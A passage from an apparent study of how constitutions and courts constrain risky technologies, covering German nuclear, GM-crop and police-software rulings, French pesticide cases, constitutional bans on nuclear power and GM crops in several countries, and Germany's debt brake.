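The duty to protect is meant for cases like that of the farmer at Kalkar, who wanted the state to restrain somebody else. The court had developed the duty in its 1975 abortion ruling and soon applied it to nuclear power. In 1979, it rejected a complaint about a power station at Mülheim-Kärlich but held that a state that licenses a dangerous plant shares responsibility for the danger. It also held that the licensing procedure itself protects the neighbours' rights, so officials cannot treat the parts that serve this purpose as formalities.

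Most complaints of this kind fail because of how the court reviews them. When a company challenges a restriction, the court applies the full proportionality test. The restriction must serve a legitimate aim, be suitable for achieving it, go no further than necessary and be reasonable overall. A neighbour who asks for more protection has to show, as in *Neubauer*, that the state's measures are plainly inadequate. The court set out this test, which is lenient towards the state, in a 1987 case on American chemical weapons stored in West Germany.

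The court draws this distinction because, when the state restricts something, judges have one measure to assess and can ask whether a milder one would work as well. When the state has failed to act, there may be dozens of things it could do, each with its own drawbacks, and choosing among them is normally a task for parliament. As a result, however, judges examine a strict law on a risky technology more closely than a lax one.

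The court has also limited how far the size of a possible harm can make up for its low probability. In February 2010 it declined to hear a complaint by a German woman living in Zurich, who feared that the particle collider at CERN, near Geneva, would create black holes that would destroy the Earth. Even if the acceptable probability falls as the harm grows, and so should be close to zero for the end of the world, she had to give a coherent account of how the disaster could happen, and she had not. A general distrust of established physics was not enough, because then anyone could stop any research project by describing a bad enough catastrophe.

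This is a sensible filter, but it makes the duty depend on the state of research. When few independent scientists have studied a technology, it may be dangerous long before anyone can describe the danger well enough to satisfy a court.

### A strict law on genetically modified crops

In 2005 the government of Saxony-Anhalt asked Germany's constitutional court to review the federal Genetic Engineering Act. Saxony-Anhalt thought the Act was too harsh on growers and researchers. German state governments can refer a federal law directly to the court, so standing was not an issue. The Act required farmers to report a genetically modified (GM) crop three months before sowing, and the location of the field went into a public online register. Farmers also had to take precautions against the crop's spread and were liable to neighbours whose harvest it contaminated. The rules also covered plants that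 resulted accidentally from approved field trials.

Saxony-Anhalt argued that the register would lead activists to the fields they wanted to destroy, and that liability would deter scientists from running trials. The law restricted four constitutional rights: control over one's personal data, freedom to practise an occupation, property and freedom of research.

In *Application for judicial review in the matter of the Genetic Engineering Act* (2010), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld every challenged provision of the Act. It reasoned that genetic engineering intervenes in "the elementary structures of life" and that its effects may be impossible to reverse. Because scientists had not yet settled the long-term consequences, the legislature had "a particular duty of care". Article 20a of the Basic Law also required it to protect natural resources for future generations. The state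 therefore did not have to prove that GM crops were harmful before regulating them strictly. The court also relied on its earlier *Kalkar* decision to accept open terms such as "reliability" and "knowledge", which parliament had used to describe who may handle GM crops.

It is hard to tell how much Article 20a contributed to the ruling. The court also cited people's right to life and health, and the property and occupational freedom of farmers who wanted to grow other crops. Some of the provisions implemented an EU directive. The court would probably have upheld the law without Article 20a, although the article strengthened the case for it.

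The challenge came from a government that wanted looser rules, so the court mainly had to decide whether the constitution permitted rules this strict, not whether it required them. The court came closest to requiring them when it considered accidental releases, warning that a law that left out such releases would have risked breaching parliament's responsibility for natural resources.

The Federal Constitutional Court (2010) also held that parliament had discretion to loosen some of the act's rules. A 2008 amendment, meant to promote GM research and use, had removed a ban on acts that endangered the coexistence of different kinds of farming. The amendment also let growers skip precautions that served only a neighbour's economic interests if the neighbour waived them in writing or did not answer an enquiry within a month. The change was not a severe test of Article 20a, because precautions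 for health and the environment stayed in place.

A state-duty clause can thus help a legislature defend strict rules when companies sue over them. It helps much less against a later legislature that wants to relax the rules, especially since no individual can bring a claim based on Article 20a alone.

### Paying for a change of course

*Kalkar* obliges parliament to reconsider a technology when circumstances change, but by then companies may have built plants in reliance on the old law. Germany's phase-out of nuclear power raised this problem. A 2002 act gave each reactor a fixed amount of electricity to produce before it had to close. In autumn 2010, a new majority added enough to keep the reactors running for another 12 years on average. After the accident at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011, parliament withdrew the additional amounts and set fixed closing dates for the first time. The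 energy companies E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall filed complaints.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2016) held that most of the nuclear phase-out was constitutional. Parliament could respond to Fukushima "even without any new findings as to dangers", and it could withdraw the 2010 extension of reactor lifetimes without compensation. The law was not an expropriation because the state had not acquired the companies' property.

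The law violated property rights in two ways. Its closing dates prevented two companies from using substantial parts of their 2002 allowances. It also did not compensate companies for investments they had made in reliance on the extension, which had lasted only a few months. The court gave parliament until 30 June 2018 to correct both violations. Parliament's first attempt failed, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion.

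The constitution did not prevent Germany from abandoning nuclear power, but it made the change more expensive. The 2002 act contributed to the cost by giving the companies certainty about the precise amounts of electricity they could still produce. The court treated their expectation of using those amounts as worth protecting, although a licence is not normally property in German law. A legislature that expects to tighten its rules on a new technology can reduce later claims by promising less at the start.

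### Police software that learns

On 16 February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let the police analyse their stored data automatically. In Hesse, the police used software from the American company Palantir, which can link people, addresses, vehicles and past cases across separate databases. The police already held most of this data lawfully, but the court held that combining it restricts people's rights in itself, because it can produce new knowledge about them. The more data the police may use, and the more freely they may analyse it, the stronger the reason they need.

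The court found both laws unconstitutional because they set almost no limits on the data or the methods and did not require a sufficiently specific danger. It annulled Hamburg's provision but let Hesse keep using its own, with restrictions, until the end of September 2023. Hesse amended its law that summer.

The court dealt separately with self-learning systems, by which it meant artificial intelligence. Ordinary software applies patterns that police officers have chosen. A self-learning system can develop patterns of its own, combine them in further steps and make predictions about people. The court saw several dangers in this:

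- The system may move so far from its original programming that nobody can follow how it reached a result.
- The state could then lose control over it.
- It may learn to discriminate.
- If the software comes from a private company or another country, outsiders might manipulate it or gain access to the data unnoticed.

The court held that the police may use such systems only with special procedural safeguards that make up for the difficulty of checking their results. A legislature can also exclude the systems in the statute, which makes the restriction of rights less serious and so easier to justify. Neither law did so, and the court counted this against both without asking whether the police already used such systems.

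The ruling can be reconciled with *Kalkar*, where the court praised open wording, because the vague terms in the Atomic Energy Act increased what a reactor operator had to do to protect other people, while those in the police laws increased what the state could do to people. The ruling gives little guidance on AI that private companies develop, because the complainants relied on their right against intrusion by the state. Somebody who wanted protection from a company's system would have to rely on the state's duty to protect, which has a more lenient test.

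### France's precaution article

France gave its Environment Charter constitutional rank on 1 March 2005. Article 1 gives everyone the right to live in a balanced environment that respects their health. Article 5 contains the precautionary principle, which applies when environmental damage is uncertain given current knowledge but could be serious and irreversible. Public authorities must then have the risk assessed and take provisional, proportionate measures.

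The Constitutional Council first had to apply Article 5 to a statute in June 2008, when opposition politicians referred a law on GM crops. It confirmed that everything in the Charter has constitutional force. It also said it would check whether parliament itself had ignored the precautionary principle and whether parliament had made sure that other authorities would follow it. The law passed this review because it required an authorisation and an independent expert assessment before anyone could grow a GM crop, and let officials intervene if new risks came to light. The Council did object to another part of the law, which left the government to decide what information about GM crops had to be public, because Article 7 of the Charter, on environmental information, gave that task to parliament.

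In 2011, Parliament banned fracking, a way of extracting gas by breaking up rock with high-pressure fluid, and the American company Schuepbach Energy lost two exploration permits. In the 2013 case, Schuepbach challenged the ban using the precautionary principle, which is usually invoked to defend such restrictions. It argued that Article 5 allows only provisional measures, so a permanent ban violated the principle. The Council dismissed this argument as irrelevant and upheld the ban as a proportionate way to protect the environment. It also held that the permits were not property because they covered limited areas for a limited time. Companies with such permits are therefore in a weaker position than the German reactor owners, who stood to lose power stations.

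The Council did not strike down a statute under Article 5 of the Charter in either case. The GM law satisfied Article 5 by setting up a procedure, much as parliament in *Kalkar* satisfied the Basic Law by requiring regulators to follow the science. The fracking ban would probably have survived without Article 5. When the Council eventually struck down a law on pesticides under the Charter, it relied on the right in Article 1.

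### Three pesticide exemptions

Neonicotinoids are insecticides that attack the nervous system and harm bees as well as pests. France passed a ban on them in 2016 that took effect in 2018. Parliament has since voted for three exemptions, and the Constitutional Council upheld two of them.

In 2020, aphids spread a virus through France's sugar beet crop. Parliament responded by exempting the crop from the ban on neonicotinoid insecticides, and the opposition referred the exemption to the Constitutional Council. The Council accepted that neonicotinoids harm insects, birds, water and soil, and pose risks to human health. It held that parliament may limit the right in Article 1 of the Charter for the Environment only for a reason of general interest and in proportion to its aim. The exemption met this test because it covered a single crop, would end on 1 July 2023 and allowed only treated seeds,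 not spraying. In January 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a Belgian case that governments could not allow seeds treated with insecticides that the EU had banned, and France gave up the exemption for that year's crop.

Because the EU still allows acetamiprid, a neonicotinoid, EU law did not prevent France from permitting it. Senator Laurent Duplomb proposed in effect to repeal the French ban. Parliament instead chose an exemption modelled on the one for sugar beet, according to a report of the Assemblée nationale. Left-wing opposition members of both houses then referred the law to the Constitutional Council, according to *Conseil constitutionnel, decisione n. 2025-891 DC del 7 agosto 2025* (2025), a summary by the research service of Italy's constitutional court.

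On 7 August 2025 the Council struck down the exemption, which covered every kind of farming, had no end date and allowed any method of use, including spraying, which spreads the chemical more widely. According to a bill later tabled in the Sénat, the Council found that the exemption left the right in Article 1 without legal guarantees. In *France's top court blocks comeback of controversial insecticide* (2025), Leali called the ruling a significant blow to the government and the main farming lobbies. The agriculture minister pointed out that farmers elsewhere in the EU could still use acetamiprid.

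Duplomb soon proposed a second bill with narrower exemptions. An opinion by the Conseil d'État, the state's legal adviser, describes one exemption for cherries, apples and hazelnuts that would have lasted three years and applied only when production was seriously threatened. A similar measure became law through the government's emergency farm bill. The National Assembly passed that bill by 296 votes to 224 on the night of 20 July 2026 (Delacroix, *Loi d'urgence agricole*, 2026), and the Senate gave final approval the next day (David, *Le Sénat approuve le projet de loi d'urgence agricole*, 2026).

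The new exemption covers acetamiprid and a related insecticide, flupyradifurone. According to the Ministère de l'Agriculture's *La loi d'urgence pour la protection et la souveraineté agricoles* (2026), the minister asks the national health agency, Anses, whether the conditions for an exemption exist for a particular crop. If Anses finds that any condition is missing, the ban stays. Otherwise, growers can apply for a one-year exemption.

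| | 2020 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops | Sugar beet | Any | Beet, cherries, apples and hazelnuts |
| Time limit | July 2023 | None | One year, renewable twice |
| Who decides | Ministers | Government | Growers can apply only if Anses finds the conditions met |
| Ruling | Upheld | Struck down | Upheld with two reservations |

The environmental group Notre Affaire à Tous (2026) sent the Council a submission on the damage the two insecticides do to the environment and human health. The Council agreed that they cause such damage but upheld the exemption on 14 August 2026. According to *Acétamipride*, an article by the French parliamentary channel LCP, the Council accepted that parliament wanted to help certain growers cope with grave dangers to their crops and unequal competition within Europe. Its two reservations concern the area an exemption may cover and the time Anses has to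 decide. The Council cannot have insisted on treated seeds this time, since cherries and apples grow on trees already in the ground. Clear limits on crops and time seem to have mattered more.

These drafts are unusually good evidence of constitutional constraint, comparable to the two French nationalisation bills of 1982. Parliament still wanted the insecticide back, and within a year of the ruling it had passed an exemption with the limits that the 2025 version lacked. Public pressure may also have contributed, since more than two million people had signed a petition against the 2025 law. But the narrower exemption did not satisfy the petitioners' allies in parliament, so the ruling explains the particular limits better than the petition does. The Charter did not keep the insecticides banned. Opponents turned to ordinary legislation, and in October 2026 an Assembly committee rejected their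 bill to repeal the exemption (LCP, *La proposition de loi LFI visant à interdire l'acétamipride rejetée en commission*).

In the pesticide cases, the Council weighed damage that scientists had already documented. The harms of social media are more disputed, and on the day the Council upheld the 2026 exemption, it struck down a ban on social media for children under 15. It accepted that the constitution requires the state to protect children's best interests, but found that the ban disproportionately restricted their freedom of expression, partly because it could apply to services whose risks to minors "are not established" (quoted in LCP's *Fin de vie, loi agricole, réseaux sociaux…*). The precautionary principle in Article 5 covers only environmental damage, and without a similar article for other risks, uncertainty about the harm counted against the law.

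## Constitutional clauses that ban or restrict a named technology

A constitution that names a technology gives judges less to weigh. France's Environment Charter does not mention neonicotinoids, so the Constitutional Council had to weigh farmers' losses against environmental damage each time parliament changed the ban. Palau and Austria have constitutional bans on nuclear technology, and Switzerland, Ecuador, Bolivia and Mexico have constitutional restrictions on GM crops. New Zealand, by comparison, keeps out nuclear weapons and nuclear-powered ships by ordinary statute.

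A country that dislikes a technology will usually avoid it with or without a clause, so the most informative cases are those where a majority of voters or legislators wanted to do what the clause forbade.

### Palau's three-quarters rule

Palau, a group of islands east of the Philippines that the United States once governed under a United Nations trusteeship, drafted a constitution in 1979 that bans nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, nuclear power plants and nuclear waste. International IDEA's *Materials to accompany an application for registration* reproduces the one exception, which requires the "express approval of not less than three-fourths (3/4) of the votes cast" in a referendum on that specific question. A separate article, in the Constitute Project's *Palau 1981 (rev. 1992)*, sets the same threshold for any treaty that would allow such weapons.

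In 1979, 92 per cent of about 7,000 voters approved Palau's constitution. According to Cultural Survival's *Banning Nuclear Weapons*, Tosiwa Nakamura, who had proposed the nuclear clause, attributed the result to memories of the war. Palauans also knew what American nuclear tests had done to people elsewhere in Micronesia. The United States objected to the clause because its navy neither confirms nor denies that a ship carries nuclear weapons. Palau's legislature then offered voters a revised draft that the United States could accept. Voters rejected it that October and approved the original again the following July.

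The dispute moved to the Compact of Free Association, an agreement under which Palau would govern itself and receive American aid while the United States controlled its defence. Palauans voted on the compact seven times between 1983 and 1990. Each time, about 60 to 73 per cent of voters supported it, short of the three-quarters that the constitution required. In the closest vote, in August 1987, the compact failed by fewer than 200 votes.

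The government tried twice to get around the threshold. By 1986, negotiators had added a promise to the compact that the United States would not use, test or store nuclear weapons in Palau, though American ships and aircraft could still pass through without revealing what they carried. After 72 per cent of voters approved this version, the president declared that a simple majority was enough, but Palau's Supreme Court disagreed. In August 1987, the government won a referendum on amending the constitution so that a simple majority could approve the compact. A group of women elders challenged the amendment in court, withdrew after threats and violence, and sued again in 1988. The courts annulled the amendment because the government had not followed the proper procedure.

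But the proper amendment procedure was easier to satisfy than the clause itself. An amendment needs a majority of the votes nationwide and in three-quarters of Palau's 16 states, according to *Constitutional Amendment In Palau* (2015). A 73 per cent vote had not been enough to approve the compact, but in November 1992 about 62 per cent of voters approved a new amendment that lowered the threshold for the compact to a simple majority. A year later 68 per cent approved the compact, and it took effect in October 1994. The three-quarters rule still applies to everything else the clause covers, including nuclear power plants.

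Public opinion alone would not have stopped the compact in Palau, which would have passed in 1983 under a simple-majority rule. The clause delayed it by a decade and probably helped Palau get the promise on storage and testing, since the American negotiators needed to win over some of the clause's supporters. The delay also brought years of bitter conflict and held up Palau's independence. If the drafters wanted the threshold to last, they should have applied it to amendments of the clause as well.

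### Austria and New Zealand, where majorities kept the ban

Austria gave up nuclear power when it already had a finished power station, at Zwentendorf on the Danube. In a referendum on 5 November 1978, 50.5 per cent of voters opposed switching it on. Parliament responded that December with an ordinary statute that banned building nuclear power stations or starting up existing ones.

The company that owned Zwentendorf claimed compensation of 7.2 billion schillings (about €524 million at Austria's later euro conversion rate), according to a ruling in the legal database JUSLINE. The Constitutional Court found no violation of the right to property. In a second ruling, also in JUSLINE, it held that parliament did not have to compensate the company because public bodies bore the entire loss. Germany, whose reactors belonged to large energy companies, had to pay far more when it changed its nuclear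 policy.

A simple majority could have repealed the statute. Supporters of nuclear power campaigned for years to reopen the question, and their last serious attempt failed in parliament in 1985. The Chernobyl accident the next year, which spread radioactive material over much of Austria, ended the debate. In 1997 almost 250,000 people signed a petition calling for a constitutional ban.

The Federal Constitutional Act for a Nonnuclear Austria (1999) forbids "facilities with the purpose of obtaining energy by nuclear fission", in much the same terms as the 1978 statute. It also bans nuclear weapons and most transport of fissile material, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Members of all five parties in parliament proposed the act, and the committee that examined it supported it unanimously, according to the Nationalrat's *Bericht und Antrag des Verfassungsausschusses* (1999).

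Parliament can amend the act by a two-thirds vote, and for a long time Austria's two largest parties together had enough seats to do so. No government has tried. The ban on nuclear power has held, but its constitutional status explains little of this. The ban had already lasted 21 years as an ordinary statute, including the only period when anyone seriously wanted to repeal it, and by 1999 no one in parliament still did. The constitutional act might still matter if opinion changes, for example if a future government wants to build small reactors to cut emissions.

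New Zealand restricted nuclear weapons and nuclear-powered ships through an ordinary statute, without constitutional entrenchment. In February 1985 its Labour government turned away an American destroyer because the United States would not disclose whether the ship carried nuclear weapons. The United States suspended its defence commitments to New Zealand in 1986. In 1987 parliament passed the New Zealand Nuclear Free Zone, Disarmament, and Arms Control Act. The act bars nuclear-powered ships from the country's internal waters and admits foreign warships only if the prime minister is satisfied that they carry no nuclear weapons. It does not ban nuclear power stations on land.

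The National Party had opposed the act but promised to keep it before winning the 1990 election, and no government since has repealed it. American pressure seems to have made the policy more popular by turning it into a matter of national independence. In 2016 the United States sent a destroyer to New Zealand for the first time in more than 30 years, after the prime minister made the finding the act requires.

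New Zealand and Palau both resisted the United States over its policy of neither confirming nor denying the presence of nuclear weapons. New Zealand's ordinary statute outlasted Palau's entrenched clause, at least where the clause conflicted with American defence plans, probably because New Zealand was better able to withstand a dispute with the United States. Palau had about 15,000 people and depended on the United States for most of its budget, and most of its voters were willing to compromise from the start.

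### A Swiss ban that outlived its clause

Article 120 of the Swiss constitution covers the misuse of gene technology but does not ban any crop. In 1998 two-thirds of voters rejected an initiative that would have banned the release of GM organisms into the environment. Parliament then passed the Gene Technology Act of 2003, which allowed farmers to grow GM crops with a licence.

On 27 November 2005, 55.7 per cent of Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on GM crops and farm animals, against the advice of the government and parliament. The ban went into the constitution partly because Swiss citizens cannot propose a federal statute. They can force a vote on a statute that parliament has passed, but a popular initiative can only amend the constitution.

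The constitutional ban ran until 27 November 2010 and allowed strictly controlled planting for research, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *GMO-free agriculture* (2009). By May 2008, the Federal Council, the Swiss government, had decided to propose an extension through the Gene Technology Act because it wanted more time for research. Parliament agreed and has repeatedly extended the ban since, most recently to the end of 2030, according to the Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*. By then the ban will have lasted 25 years, though the constitution required only the first five.

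Parliament extended the ban without a court order and could have let it lapse without any risk of judicial review, because Swiss judges have to apply federal statutes even when they conflict with the constitution. The extensions had broad political support. GMWatch, a campaign site, reported that in 2021 the minister responsible, Simonetta Sommaruga, pointed to strong demand for GM-free farming among the public and within the industry, which saw it as a competitive advantage. The House of Representatives backed the latest extension by 153 votes to 42, according to Swissinfo. Opponents of GM crops could also have gathered signatures for a referendum on any law that permitted them.

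The clause probably mattered most in 2005, when it overrode a parliament that had just chosen to license GM crops. After that, a farmer who wanted to grow them had to persuade politicians to end an existing ban, which is harder than objecting to a new one. Farmers and retailers also had five years to get used to selling Swiss food as GM-free. It is difficult to tell how much of the later support for the ban came from its already being in place, because many Swiss people disliked GM crops before it existed.

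New breeding techniques are dividing that coalition. Gene editing can change a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species, and some legislators wanted to exempt such plants from the moratorium. According to the science platform naturalsciences.ch, a narrow majority in the upper house, the Council of States, refused. The two houses then extended the moratorium without an exemption but told the government to draft risk-based rules for the new techniques.

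The Swiss government published a draft Breeding Technologies Act in spring 2025. It follows the EU's criteria for deciding which plants count as products of the new techniques. The EU sorts these plants into two categories, with lighter rules for one, but the draft would require an environmental risk assessment for all of them and would make the products recognisable to consumers. In June 2026, after the EU had adopted its rules, the industry association scienceindustries (2026) complained that the draft would make the techniques considerably harder to use in practice. Opponents of gene editing, meanwhile, are again seeking a constitutional amendment, through a popular initiative that would entrench risk assessment and labelling.

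### Ecuador's court and the meaning of "transgenic"

Ecuador's 2008 constitution goes much further than Switzerland's by declaring the country free of transgenic crops and seeds (Article 401). The president can request an exception in the national interest but must give reasons, and the National Assembly must approve it. Article 15 bans GM organisms that harm human health, ecosystems or food sovereignty, meaning a country's control over its food system.

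Because the exception does not require a supermajority, a president with an ordinary majority in the Assembly could allow a GM crop without amending the constitution, provided they openly made the case for it.

President Rafael Correa, who came to regard the ban as a mistake, did not use this procedure. In October 2016 two of his ministers announced field trials of GM maize. The Assembly then passed a seed law. Shortly before leaving office, Correa used a partial veto to rewrite Article 56 of the law so that GM seeds could enter the country for research, according to the advocacy group GRAIN. The Assembly accepted the change on 1 June 2017.

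Farmers' organisations and environmental groups challenged the law in the Constitutional Court. Researchers had expected to start the trials in 2018, but the pending cases stopped them, according to the US Department of Agriculture's *Agricultural Biotechnology Annual* (2020). In January 2022 the court struck down Article 56. A thesis from Ecuador's Catholic University, *Los transgénicos en la Constitución y en la legislación del Ecuador*, says that the article let GM seeds in without the special procedure, and that the court also annulled three related articles.

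This is good evidence that the clause constrained the government. The president and a majority of the Assembly wanted the trials, and the state's research institute was ready to run them, but the clause stopped them for about four years before any judgment. The ruling was narrower than campaigners sometimes suggest. *Guía de jurisprudencia constitucional* (Narváez Benavides, 2025), the court's own guide to its case law, lists the ruling under defects of procedure. The court did not need to decide whether research on GM crops could ever be allowed.

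The clause has been less effective on farms, where it is much harder to enforce than it is against trials run by a ministry. In 2018 campaigners found GM soya growing in Los Ríos province. Two farmers' organisations went to court with the ombudsman's help, and in January 2019 a local judge ordered that the province remain free of GM crops, as FAO's *Court ruling confirming the implementation of the Constitutional measure* recounts. Guillén Jarrín (2023), in *Análisis del régimen jurídico ecuatoriano sobre el uso de transgénicos*, cites research in the same province which found that traders smuggle in GM seed and sell it to farmers without telling them it is GM.

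The environmental group Acción Ecológica also challenged parts of the 2017 environmental code and its regulations, which set rules for genetically modified organisms without repeating the constitutional ban on transgenic seeds and crops. In Corte Constitucional del Ecuador's *Sentencia 27-19-IN/25* (2025), eight of the nine judges dismissed the case, holding that the ban applies whether or not a statute repeats it. But under their definition, an organism is transgenic only if it contains genes from another species, so one altered with the gene-editing tool CRISPR is genetically modified but not transgenic.

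The judges could have read Article 401 more broadly. It bans "transgenic" crops, but its exception covers "genetically modified" ones, which suggests that the drafters used the two terms interchangeably. An exception for gene-edited crops would be pointless if the ban did not cover them. The court did not discuss this argument. Since 2023 the agriculture ministry has had a technical guide on seeds from what it calls precision breeding, but the court declined to rule on the guide because the lawsuit had not challenged it. Gene-edited seeds therefore seem to fall outside the ban, though Article 401 also prohibits "risky or experimental" biotechnologies, and campaigners could bring another case on that ground.

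The lone dissenter, Alejandra Cárdenas Reyes, objected to a different part of the ruling. One of the regulations states that a lack of scientific knowledge does not necessarily indicate a particular level of risk. She argued that this provision disables the constitution's precautionary principle.

The clause also depends on the constitution surviving. Nine days after the ruling, Ecuadorians voted down President Daniel Noboa's proposal for an assembly to write a new one.

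### Soya in Bolivia and maize in Mexico

Bolivia's farmers were already growing GM soya when the country adopted its constitution in 2009. The government had approved a herbicide-resistant variety in 2005, and soya was one of the main exports of the lowland region of Santa Cruz. Article 255 of the constitution, on treaties, lists among its principles a ban on importing, producing and selling GM organisms that damage health and the environment, but Article 409 leaves the production, import and sale of GM products to ordinary legislation.

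Legislators used the second article to protect native crops but not to ban GM soya. A 2011 law prohibits GM seed for species of which Bolivia is a centre of origin or diversity, such as potatoes and maize. Soya falls outside this ban because it comes from East Asia. In 2014 the French campaign site Inf'OGM reported that even forbidden GM soya was spreading, and by the end of that decade nearly all of Bolivia's soya was genetically modified.

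The restrictions on other crops have also been politically contested. In May 2020 an interim government ordered fast-track assessment of GM maize, wheat, sugar cane, cotton and soya. Bolivia's ombudsman, the Defensoría del Pueblo, brought a constitutional suit over GM crops, relying on the protection for native species and genetic heritage. A newly elected government revoked the order in 2021. The change of government is enough to explain the reversal without any effect from the constitution. The constitution made little difference for soya because its drafters had left parliament free to accommodate the existing industry.

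Mexico adopted its clause after losing a trade dispute. A presidential decree of February 2023 banned GM maize in tortillas and dough, and told officials to phase it out of other food and animal feed. The United States, which sells Mexico large amounts of GM maize, mostly for animal feed, brought a case under the USMCA, the two countries' trade agreement with Canada. In December 2024 a panel ruled that Mexico had not based its measures on an adequate risk assessment. In a statement carried by Northern Ag Network's *United States Prevails in USMCA Dispute with Mexico on Biotech Corn*, the American agriculture secretary, Tom Vilsack, said the measures contradicted decades of evidence that such crops were safe.

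Mexico withdrew the restrictions on use and, within three months of the ruling, amended its constitution. The amendment bans the cultivation of GM maize but not imports. According to *Mexico Bans the Cultivation of Genetically Modified Corn*, an analysis by the American law firm Beveridge & Diamond, "any other use" of GM maize must be evaluated to ensure that it does not threaten biosafety, public health or Mexico's biocultural heritage. The firm thinks this requirement could support new restrictions on imports. If Mexico imposed them, the constitution would not protect it from another trade case, because a state cannot use its domestic law to excuse breaching a treaty.

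The amendment has changed little on farms so far because a Mexican judge had already suspended permits for commercial planting of GM maize in 2013, after scientists, farmers and campaigners brought a class action. Higher courts left the suspension in place. The amendment turned this temporary court order into a lasting rule, which could matter if a later government wants to license GM maize. But the governing party and its allies had the two-thirds majority needed to adopt the clause, and a future coalition of the same size could remove it.

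### What kept the bans in place

| Country | Form of the ban | Main pressure against it | Result | Likely effect beyond public opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palau | Constitution, with a 75 per cent threshold | United States and a majority of voters | Held for about ten years, then amended for the compact | Large |
| Austria | Statute from 1978, constitution from 1999 | Supporters of nuclear power, until the mid-1980s | Held | Little |
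| New Zealand | Statute | United States | Held | No constitutional clause |
| Switzerland | Constitution for five years, then statute | Parliament in 2005, now plant breeders | Held | Large at first, then small |
| Ecuador | Constitution, with exceptions by special procedure | President and Assembly | Stopped research trials, but farmers grew smuggled GM seed | Large for the state, small on farms |
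| Bolivia | Constitution that leaves the rules to statute | Soya exporters | GM soya continued | Little |
| Mexico | Constitution, for cultivation only | United States and seed companies | Held since 2025 | Little so far |

In Palau and Ecuador, where the constitution most clearly blocked something those in power wanted, opponents of the technology were organised and could go to court. The Palauan elders and Ecuadorian farmers' groups resemble the unions in Chilton and Versteeg's theory. The constitution gave these groups a legal argument they would otherwise have lacked. Ecuador also lets any citizen challenge a statute. In Switzerland, organised supporters achieved a similar result through referendums, without help from the courts.

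Bans were easier to keep when few people at home made money from the technology. Ecuador had no legal GM seed industry to protest, New Zealand had no nuclear industry, and the Austrian state itself bore the loss at Zwentendorf. Bolivia, the counterexample, suggests that a clause adopted before an industry develops can keep it from forming, but that drafters who act later will come under pressure to exempt it. This is supported by the case of Mexico, where farmers had no commercial GM maize to lose in 2025. American exporters did have sales to lose, and the amendment spared them.

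The bans also tend to exempt activities in which other countries have an interest. Switzerland's moratorium does not apply to imported GM food and animal feed. Austria's act limits the transport of fissile material only where international law does not require otherwise, which allowed for the common nuclear market that Austria had entered when it joined the EU. Such exceptions make a ban less effective, since Swiss consumers can still buy imported GM food, but they also remove the foreign opponents who would have the most reason to attack it. Palau's clause contained no such exception for the United States, its most powerful partner, which spent more than a decade pressing for one.

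A constitutional clause that names a technology can become imprecise as the technology changes. When Ecuador adopted Article 401, nearly every commercial GM crop contained genes from another organism, so "transgenic" and "genetically modified" covered much the same plants. That changed with CRISPR gene editing, which scientists developed in 2012 and which can modify a plant without adding genes from another organism. Mexico's drafters knew about this problem, so they banned techniques that "overcome natural barriers" to reproduction or recombination, and gave transgenic crops as an example. Courts will still have to decide whether a small edit that could have arisen by natural mutation overcomes such a barrier. The Swiss parliament can settle the same question by ordinary legislation, which is quicker but also gives plant breeders a chance to weaken the rules.

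The long lives of the Austrian and New Zealand statutes are weak evidence that entrenchment is unnecessary. People remember those two because they lasted, and other ordinary bans have not. In 2010 Sweden lifted its ban on new reactors and Germany loosened its nuclear phase-out. A 2003 Belgian act prohibited new nuclear power stations and set closing dates for existing ones, but the Chamber of Representatives repealed those rules in May 2025 by 102 votes to 8, with 31 abstentions.

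A constitutional ban on nuclear power in Belgium would have delayed repeal until after an election, but it would not have given opponents of nuclear power a permanent veto. Belgium must hold an election between declaring an article of its constitution open to amendment and changing it, so supporters of nuclear power would have had to wait for the next parliament, and voters could have changed its makeup. Amendments also need two-thirds of the votes in parliament, and the repeal won far more than that in the chamber.

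## Constitutional clauses that set a number or an exact rule

A word such as "transgenic" can become less precise as technology changes, so drafters who want to leave less to interpretation sometimes write a number into the constitution. Germany's Basic Law limits government borrowing to a share of GDP. The constitutions of Bhutan and Kenya set a minimum share of land under trees. New York's constitution gives no figure but bans nearly all logging in its state forests.

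### How Germany calculates its debt limit

Until 2009, Germany's Basic Law let the federal government borrow as much as it planned to invest, and more when the economy was out of balance. Governments interpreted both conditions loosely, and the debt grew for decades. In 2009, two-thirds majorities in both chambers of parliament replaced this rule with the debt brake (*Schuldenbremse*).

Under the debt brake, the federal budget must in principle balance without borrowing, but borrowing of up to 0.35 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) satisfies this requirement. The federal states got no such allowance. Officials work out the federal limit in steps:

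1. They take 0.35 per cent of GDP. For an economy of €4 trillion, that is €14 billion.
2. They estimate how far the economy is from its normal output. Each euro of lost output costs the federal budget about 20 cents in lower taxes and higher benefits. If output is €40 billion below normal, the limit therefore rises by about €8 billion, to €22 billion. In a boom it falls in the same way.
3. They leave out loans and similar transactions that give the government an asset in return. If it lends €5 billion to the state railway, it can borrow €27 billion in all.

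The Bundestag can also lift the limit by declaring a natural catastrophe or another unusual emergency that is beyond the state's control and seriously damages its finances.

Nobody can observe an economy's normal output, so the second step relies on a model, and a different model gives a different limit. The amount that the finance minister may borrow is therefore partly an estimate, even though the constitution sets an exact figure of 0.35 per cent.

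### Sixty billion euros for a climate fund

The limit was easy to respect at first, because low interest rates and high tax receipts meant the federal government needed no new debt between 2014 and 2019. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Bundestag declared an emergency and authorised about €240 billion of borrowing for 2021, of which €60 billion turned out to be unnecessary.

A new coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats took office that December. It wanted to spend more on climate projects, but the Free Democrats had ruled out both higher taxes and a looser debt brake. In February 2022 the coalition therefore transferred the unused permission to borrow to the Energy and Climate Fund, one of several special funds outside the government's core budget.

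The scheme depended on the coalition counting the debt when the fund received permission to borrow, rather than when it borrowed. All €60 billion therefore counted towards 2021, when the limit was suspended, although the fund would spend the money in later years, when the limit might apply again. The sum equalled about four years of borrowing at 0.35 per cent.

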